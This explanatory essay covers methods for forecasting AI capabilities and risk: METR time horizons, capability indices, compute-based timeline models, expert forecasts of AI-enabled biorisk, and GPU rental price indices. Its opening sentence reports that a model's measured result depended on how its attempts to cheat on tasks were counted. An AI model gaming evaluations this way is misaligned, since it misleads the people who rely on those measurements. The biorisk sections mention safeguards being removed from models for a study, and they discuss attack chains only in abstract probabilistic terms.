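In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A month later METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round of measurements that METR published in November. The new suite has tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows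 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### One year ahead from 320 minutes

METR's January table put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. If d is the doubling time in days, then

horizon one year later = 320 minutes × 2^(365/d)

The same table gives a doubling time for each of three windows:

| Window | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
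|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.8 | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.1 | 93 hours |

A doubling time of 207 days, a little closer to the original paper's "seven months", would give 18 hours instead of 19.

The highest forecast in the table is almost five times the lowest. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts of 57 and 26 hours, a ratio of about two. So the choice of window matters more than the stated sampling error in the slope. The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, and over one year this matters nearly as much as the window. But an error in the starting value multiplies every later forecast by the same factor, while the ratio between the windows' forecasts keeps growing. After two years, the lowest and highest forecasts are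 70 hours and about 1,600 hours.

Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, because the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Forecasters cannot tell from the data alone which window is best. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first estimate of a faster pace since 2024 came from only six models. The post argues that the faster pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A forecaster who accepts this causal argument has a reason to use the longer window, even if recent points lie above its trend line.

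In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, published a compromise forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. By March, when Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, she considered her forecast much too conservative. The three lines in the table would have put the horizon at about 7, 8 and 10 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. All three are within the model's measured interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so this measurement alone could not show which line was right.

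### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), so that a trend can continue after any single benchmark saturates. The method resembles the way exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

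Epoch estimates all these numbers together from a table of models' benchmark scores, in which many cells are empty. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both of their benchmarks. A high score on a benchmark that most models fail raises a model's estimated capability, C, more than a high score on an easy one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one benchmark has a difficulty of 150, another has a difficulty of 170, and both have a slope of 0.12. When the best model's capability rises from 150 to 165, its expected score goes from 50% to 86% on the first and from 8% to 35% on the second. The same gain on the index can therefore look like the end of progress on one benchmark and the start of it on another.

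Forecasters can also use the curve in the other direction, to estimate a benchmark score from an index score. When Cotra made her January forecasts, the index covered 37 benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 154. The top score had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of 2026, which corresponds to about 85% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. She expected the actual score to be nearer 80%, because she thought progress would probably slow as models approached the ceiling. The curve already flattens there, so lowering the estimate to 80% was a further judgement on her part.

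The index predicts a model's scores on individual benchmarks accurately only to the extent that one number can summarize the model's abilities. If a laboratory trains a model mainly for mathematics, the model will score higher than predicted on FrontierMath and may score lower on other benchmarks.

The trend a forecaster finds also depends on which models they can see. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to results for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the speed-up was 1.9 times on a benchmark index that Anthropic uses (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher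 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case "twice as fast" partly reflects the choice of baseline.

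### Models built from inputs

An input-based model asks how much computation a very capable AI would need and when somebody will be able to afford it. In outline,

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Computation per dollar depends on chip prices, and algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation a newer method needs for the same result. Epoch's *Direct Approach* model, released in May 2023, estimates how much computation is needed to train *transformative AI*, which here means AI that pushes the world's yearly output at least 15% above its previous peak. It bases this estimate on *scaling laws*, which relate a model's errors to the computation used in training. It then calculates, for each year, the probability that the largest training run uses at least that much computation.

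Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put other people's forecasts into this model. The forecasts came from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and revised their answers for four months in 2022. The researchers replaced three of Epoch's inputs and kept the rest:

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
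|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, in powers of ten a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

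Growth in spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input, with algorithmic progress close behind. Spending matters this much because its growth compounds. Over ten years, the cost of a training run grows from $60 million to between $1.1 billion and $40 billion at Epoch's rates, and from $35 million to between $65 million and $99 million at the superforecasters' rates. Anyone who uses such a model is therefore relying on a forecast of AI investment.

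Some forecasters explained their low numbers by writing that training costs had seemed stuck around $10 million for several years, that easy money was ending, or that developers would run short of data. They also knew that the computation needed to reach a given score in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 0.23 powers of ten a year. That rate is above the superforecasters' whole range, so they were predicting a slowdown in algorithmic progress. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, while Epoch could draw on later research. The ranges are also not quite comparable, since Epoch's are 80% intervals and the tournament's run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th.

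The last two rows of the table show a much larger disagreement. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gives 53% by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. They may doubt that enough computation would lead to transformative AI, or that very capable AI would make the economy grow by 15% a year. Replacing the inputs cannot reveal such doubts because the structure of the model stays the same. Epoch presented the output as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its staff's overall view. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test the core assumptions of compute-based models and compare their predictions with outcomes.

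### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its timelines on METR's time horizon. Its model's forecasts include the arrival date of an *automated coder*, an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model, which METR (2026) mentions in its February progress report.

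The model's most important parameter sets how difficult each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before, and METR's data barely constrain it. According to the METR author's January note, changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

A simpler calculation in calendar time shows how this happens. Let the first doubling take T days and each later one take r times as long as the one before. Then

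time for n doublings = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is 1, every doubling takes T days and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is *superexponential*. With T = 131 days and a start at 320 minutes, three doublings lead to a horizon of 43 hours, and twelve lead to about 11 years of full-time work:

| r | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 320 days | 1.7 years |
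| 0.9 | 355 days | 2.6 years |
| 1.0 | 393 days | 4.3 years |
| 1.1 | 434 days | 7.7 years |

After three doublings, the four cases are less than four months apart. METR's interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a range of 321 to 483 days for three doublings, so forecasters can barely distinguish the cases using the data. By the twelfth doubling, the slowest case takes more than four times as long as the fastest.

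When r is below 1, the horizon also becomes infinite after T/(1 − r) days. For r = 0.9, that is 1,310 days, or 3.6 years. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so a model that can do five-minute tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can do five-hour tasks. Critics therefore object that a forecaster who assumes such a curve has largely assumed the date.

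A reasonable argument for assuming superexponential growth is that an AI as capable as people at everything could do tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The METR author therefore accepts that growth will eventually become superexponential, but the argument doesn't establish when growth will depart from the exponential trend or how sharply.

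One early test went against a sharply superexponential trend in AI time horizons. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, up from the previous record of 20. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the superexponential curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. The record was still only 3.1 hours in May 2026, so that curve rose too early, but a gentler one could still fit.

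The project has kept revising its inputs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. That is close to METR's figure since 2023 and much shorter than its long-run figure of 196.5 days, which would make every duration in the table above 1.5 times as long.

The AI Futures Project defends its choice of data by saying that METR's benchmark is the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, in a statement quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. Its staff also did well in a contest to forecast AI in 2025, where those who shared their results placed 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. But the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so good one-year forecasts are weak evidence for any particular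 long-range curve.

### From benchmark tasks to useful work

Some critics reject the measure itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care METR put into its tasks but objects to measuring their difficulty by how long they take humans. Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. The tasks seldom penalize mistakes, and none requires working with other agents.

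METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones. Its author responds that the slope of the trend matters more than any single horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a large timing error has little effect on the long-run doubling time. This answers the complaint about the human sample fairly well for the period since 2019. It is less convincing for the recent acceleration, which, as one of the author's colleagues pointed out, depends on long tasks that mostly have no measured times.

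How much task messiness matters for a forecast depends on whether it shortens time horizons by a constant factor or slows their growth. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but grew at a similar exponential rate. A constant gap of that size is five to seven doublings, so if horizons double every 131 days, computer use would trail software by about two years. If the gap widened, the delay would keep growing, which would be a much bigger problem for the forecast.

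In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is widening. He compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. This is more direct evidence about useful work than any benchmark, but it covers only four months. Employees also choose which tasks to give to AI, and if they hand over harder ones as models improve, measured success will rise more slowly than ability.

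METR's November measurements support part of his case. Time horizons on checkable tasks continued to grow exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which gives some reason to expect slower gains on work that needs judgement. Predicting how much AI will speed up research therefore requires more than a time horizon. The METR author suggests measuring how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves.

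## Forecasting risks that have little or no history

Someone who forecasts METR's next time horizon usually finds out within months how far off they were, but someone who puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year may never find out. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% if that estimate is right, and still 86% if the true risk is five times higher, at 1.5% a year. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

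Forecasters have even less history to learn from when the risks are larger. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. Nobody would be left after human extinction to score the forecasts or collect on a bet, so a market price can't replace the missing track record. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

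A warning can lead people to prevent the disaster, so a risk forecast is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which safeguards they assumed.

### Splitting a threat into steps

Without a past frequency for the whole event, forecasters often split it into steps and estimate each one:

P(disaster) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 5, given steps 1 to 4)

Take an invented threat, in which criminals use a stolen AI model to cause a long national power cut within ten years. A forecaster estimates each step on its own, without assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and gets the figures in the first column of numbers:

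| Step | Estimated alone | If security is lax | If security is strict | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal a leading model | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| The model's safeguards fail | 40% | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| The grid has serious unrepaired flaws | 30% | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Operators miss the intrusion | 30% | 50% | 10% | 49% |
| Backup systems fail | 50% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
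| **All five** | **0.9%** | **7.4%** | **0.02%** | **3.7%** |

Suppose that security is either lax everywhere or strict everywhere, with equal probability. Each of the forecaster's five estimates is correct, because it is the average of the lax and strict figures beside it. But the true risk is the average of 7.4% (if security is lax) and 0.02% (if it is strict), or 3.7%, about four times the forecaster's 0.9%. Every step that happens is evidence that security is lax, which makes the next step more likely. By the time four steps have happened, lax security is more than 99% certain. The last column takes this into account, and its five figures multiply to 3.7%.

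Multiplying the separate estimates can also overstate the risk. For example, if the theft of a model frightened grid operators into repairing their systems, the later steps would become less likely.

The chain also covers only one route to a power cut. A hostile state with its own model wouldn't need to steal one, and attackers might get in through an equipment supplier. If these routes had independent chances of 2% and 1%, the total would be

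1 − (0.963 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 6.6%

Leaving a route out can only lower the total, since an extra way for something to happen never makes it less likely.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied this method to epidemics started by lone attackers. The model starts with the number of people who could engineer a virus without being stopped. It multiplies this by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. It then multiplies the result by the estimated deaths per epidemic to get the expected harm. Righetti drew the inputs from case studies, similar events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

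Righetti's central estimate is 0.15% a year, rising to 1.0% if AI taught the laboratory skills to an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees and also helped attackers plan. In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes most of the newcomers are less likely to try than trained biologists. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.02–1.4% and 0.15–13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, although Righetti's figures may have influenced theirs. Righetti describes this as one narrow route and leaves out attacks by states, so the result isn't an estimate of the total biological risk from AI.

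### Linking tests to risks

Researchers can measure some steps directly, for instance by testing whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. These *proxy indicators* produce results long before any disaster, but someone still has to judge how much the results matter. At the end of 2024, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that studies of the subject were at an early stage and often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency.

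A *conditional forecast* connects the indicator to the risk by giving the probability of disaster if a test has a certain result, or if a government adopts a certain policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because an official given only a 20% chance of an event learns little about whether a given action would change that chance.

Comparing two conditional forecasts doesn't necessarily reveal the effect of a policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of mask mandates. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an outbreak is severe. They propose asking instead what would happen if the policy started immediately and everything else were the same at that moment.

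### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used conditional forecasts to study how language models might affect the risk of an epidemic. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports these expert medians:

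| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include a legal requirement for suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders, and measures to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions. The experts therefore expected policy to remove most of the added risk.

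Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who gave a probability of 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists must have thought a match at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once AI reached that level, a consistent forecaster would have had to raise the overall figure to about 1.5%.

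A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't make such a large revision. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result was known. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. The panel was different, so this doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But either these respondents thought the virology test mattered less than the first panel had expected, or people revise their forecasts less than they say they will.

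The same respondents also predicted the result of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks:

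| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each group had about 76 people, so the result amounts to roughly five successes against four. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, but it was unlikely to miss a rise from 12% to 27%.

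Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the study in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median was then 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

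These two indicators have moved forecasters' expectations in opposite directions. AI did much better than expected at answering virologists' questions and much worse than expected at helping novices with practical work. The second result is closer to the threat, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Laboratory trials offer little help with a question about extinction by 2100. *Reciprocal scoring* gives forecasters a reason to work on such questions anyway. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median:

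penalty = (own forecast − other group's median)²

If you expect the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly, your best guess at their median will usually be your own best estimate of the truth.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also agree on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if their answers match. They could all enter zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and the prize would be the same. But if they know that at least one of them always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same answer, the others do best by doing it too.

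Another problem is that a forecaster loses money by using information the other group doesn't have. The researchers' remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team is therefore likely to find an obscure article, but not test results that an AI company keeps secret.

In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters paid by reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those paid according to the real outcomes, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but it doesn't show that their forecasts for 2100 will be right, because two groups that share a mistaken assumption can predict each other's forecasts perfectly.

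### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants also supplied the inputs for Epoch's model, used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts, revised them in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts, and wrote up each team's main arguments. They could win prizes for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

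The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. The last row of the table gives the forecasts for AI alone, with "extinction" meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors:

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

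The experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Different beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%, so the ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six. These ratios are rough because only 23 experts answered and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently.

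Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This is only limited support for the superforecasters' views. They scored better than the experts on this measure mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other. The results so far also don't show which group is more reliable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

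### Why discussion changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views because the outcomes of distant questions were unlikely to embarrass them. Participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The format probably didn't help either. In comments on the institute's announcement, participants described slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback.

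The two sides may have disagreed because they started with different worldviews. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests they have a general view of how fragile the world is. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

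The other possible explanation for the disagreement is that no evidence strong enough to settle it has arrived. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow this gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

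Bayes' rule shows why the two readings are compatible. Suppose both groups see evidence that they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies its odds by ten, so the worried group goes from 20% to 71% and the sceptics go from 0.12% to 1.2%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. Raising the sceptics even to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

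The groups were closer on a broader question over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports median probabilities of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics that AI will have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years. Much of their dispute seems to be about how soon the harm might come and how bad it would be. Estimates of epidemic risk also converged after the Active Site trial, with the middle half of the forecasts covering a much narrower range. But the respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some of that agreement may be herding.

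## Measuring what compute costs today

Companies rent AI chips every day, but they negotiate most rents privately, so a forecaster has to estimate today's price before predicting next year's. Several firms publish estimates, but these can disagree even about whether prices are rising or falling. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one measure of the H100's rent rose by 38% while another, from the same firm, fell by 1%.

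### Three markets for the same chip

SemiAnalysis researches the chip industry, sells price data and helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, so it knows many deals first-hand but has a stake in the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* divides chip rental into three parts by length of commitment.

*Short-term rentals* last less than three months. They include on-demand rentals, which a customer can start and stop at will, and spot rentals, which usually cost less because the provider can interrupt them. Much of this capacity is left over after providers sign longer contracts.

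*Mid-term contracts* run from three months to about three years. Start-ups and smaller laboratories use them, and so do large buyers when they run short of compute. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the one-year rental price the most sensitive sign of a shortage.

*Long-term deals* last four or five years, and AI laboratories dominate them. One deal may cover 50 or 100 megawatts of equipment, roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Neoclouds like these deals because they can borrow against them. Nobody posts the hourly rent, so SemiAnalysis works it out from the terms. If a laboratory agreed to pay $5 billion for 40,000 chips over five years (invented figures), the rent would be

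$5 billion / (40,000 chips × 43,800 hours) = $2.85 an hour

The laboratory often has a say in the storage and networking too, so two deals with the same hourly rent may buy different things.

Providers set a fixed on-demand price and seldom change it. Suppose a provider offers 1,000 chips at $2.50 an hour, and customers go from renting 700 to renting all 1,000. Demand has risen by at least 43%, but the posted price is still $2.50. The provider raises the price only once it expects the chips to stay rented at a higher rate, perhaps straight to $3.00. A chart of posted prices therefore stays flat for months and then jumps. Utilisation, the share of chips in use, would have shown the rise in demand much earlier, but outsiders seldom have that figure.

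The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fits this description. The middle half of on-demand H100 prices ran from $2.20 to $3.00 in every month from October 2025 to January 2026. February, March and April have no price range and are listed only as "sold out". Each is a *censored observation*, an outcome known only to lie above or below some value. The rent that would have matched demand with supply was above the posted price, but the listing doesn't show how far above.

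The "current price" of contracted compute can mean either the rent on a new contract or the average rent across all running contracts. Suppose a third of a neocloud's contracts come up for renewal each year, and the rent on new ones rises from $2.00 to $2.60. A year later, its customers pay $2.20 on average. A company about to sign a contract needs the $2.60 figure, while someone estimating the neocloud's revenue needs the $2.20 figure.

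### How the indices work

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 neoclouds and other buyers and sellers every month for its *one-year H100 index*. It reports the 25th to 75th percentile range of rents, which it checks against transaction data and deals it has helped arrange. The index covers the part of the market where most rentals take place and always uses the same contract length. The index's description doesn't mention weighting by deal size, so a small contract may count as much as a large one. Including both buyers and providers in the survey helps, because providers gain if people think rents are high and buyers gain if people think they are low.

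A monthly survey can lag in a fast market. SemiAnalysis wrote that one-year rents had passed $2 by late January 2026, but its survey range for January was $1.50 to $2.05, with a midpoint of $1.78.

SemiAnalysis publishes an hourly *composite index* of prices from neoclouds, online marketplaces, resellers and *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour. For the H100, SemiAnalysis also blends in its contract survey. Hyperscalers get more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, which raises the index because hyperscalers tend to charge more. If they charged $4.00 and everyone else $2.40, the index would be $2.80 if they had a quarter of the weight and $3.20 if they had half.

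SemiAnalysis rejects any input that jumps implausibly, and if a provider's price is missing for an hour, it carries the last available price forward for a while. These rules keep errors out, but on-demand prices normally change in jumps, so the first rule could also exclude a real increase.

Silicon Data's index covers hourly on-demand rental prices at neoclouds and excludes hyperscalers, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. A guide to the index, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, adds that it includes marketplace listings and claims that scarcity shows up first in these prices. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, argues that posted prices often change only after contract prices do. Both could be partly right, since a marketplace seller with ten chips can change a price more easily than a large neocloud with a published price list. The index is likely to lag when most of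 its inputs are fixed price lists.

Ornn's index uses only completed trades, according to the companies' announcement (Chowdhry 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*), so it excludes prices at which nobody can rent. However, the trades are for spot capacity, and spot renters may differ from those who sign long contracts. Ornn also runs a compute exchange and focuses on laboratories and neoclouds that are short of capital, as its co-founder told theCUBE. If these buyers pay more than large ones and make up much of the index, the index will overstate prices for the market as a whole.

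An index of trades can also move quickly. The investor Tunguz reported that Ornn's index for Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026. Chips were scarce then, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the small number of trades.

Exchanges plan futures on both Silicon Data's and Ornn's indices. But CF Benchmarks (2026) introduced another H100 index in July and wrote in its methodology that the market still lacked a widely established reference price.

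### Comparing the H100 readings

In March 2026 SemiAnalysis's composite stood at $2.80, and the midpoint of its one-year range was $2.35. Earlier readings show how much the gap had narrowed:

| Period | Composite | One-year contracts | Composite ÷ midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | 2.2 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 | 1.8 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | 1.7 |
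| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | 1.2 |

The composite is higher than the contract rent for several reasons. Customers pay extra for the freedom to leave. One-year customers typically pay 25% in advance, which benefits the provider. The weight on hyperscalers raises the composite further. BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* reports H100 prices from about $2.50 an hour on some decentralised platforms to over $12 at major clouds, and notes that large buyers often pay far less than the list price.

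The direction of change is a bigger problem for forecasters. From October to March, the midpoint for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite fell by four cents. The composite includes some survey data, so the listed prices in it must have fallen slightly during a severe shortage, unless the survey had almost no weight or was added late. Anyone who followed only the composite would have seen no sign of the shortage. Over the longer period since 2023, the composite fell by 58% and the contract midpoint by 21%, so a trend fitted to the composite would have predicted a much steeper fall in what one-year customers pay.

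The readings for the other two indices are from a couple of months later. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* reported that Ornn peaked at $2.94 on 25 May and then fell 3% to 9%, to between $2.68 and $2.85. Silicon Data's neocloud rate was about $2.60 in June. Traded prices may have responded to the shortage before posted prices did, and the dates don't match exactly. LeoDex also attributes the $2.94 both to Ornn's index and to a derivative based on it. If it was the derivative's price, it could include expectations about later rents.

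Switching from one index to another can easily create a false trend. Comparing the SemiAnalysis survey's $2.35 for March with Ornn's $2.94 for May would suggest that rents rose 25% in two months, but the survey's own midpoint for April was $2.40. A company budgeting for a one-year rental would do better to use the SemiAnalysis survey throughout, since it covers one-year rentals, even though it is slower and depends on what people report.

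### From chip-hours to computation

Even a perfect H100 price index would not measure how much computation a dollar buys across chips. Around April 2026, SemiAnalysis's composite prices were $2.82 an hour for the H100 and $3.68 for the newer B200. The B200 therefore cost 30% more per chip-hour, but if it does twice as much computation in an hour (an illustrative ratio), it cost 35% less per unit of computation. The input-based models of AI progress use computation per dollar, so the relevant price for them is the one per unit of computation.

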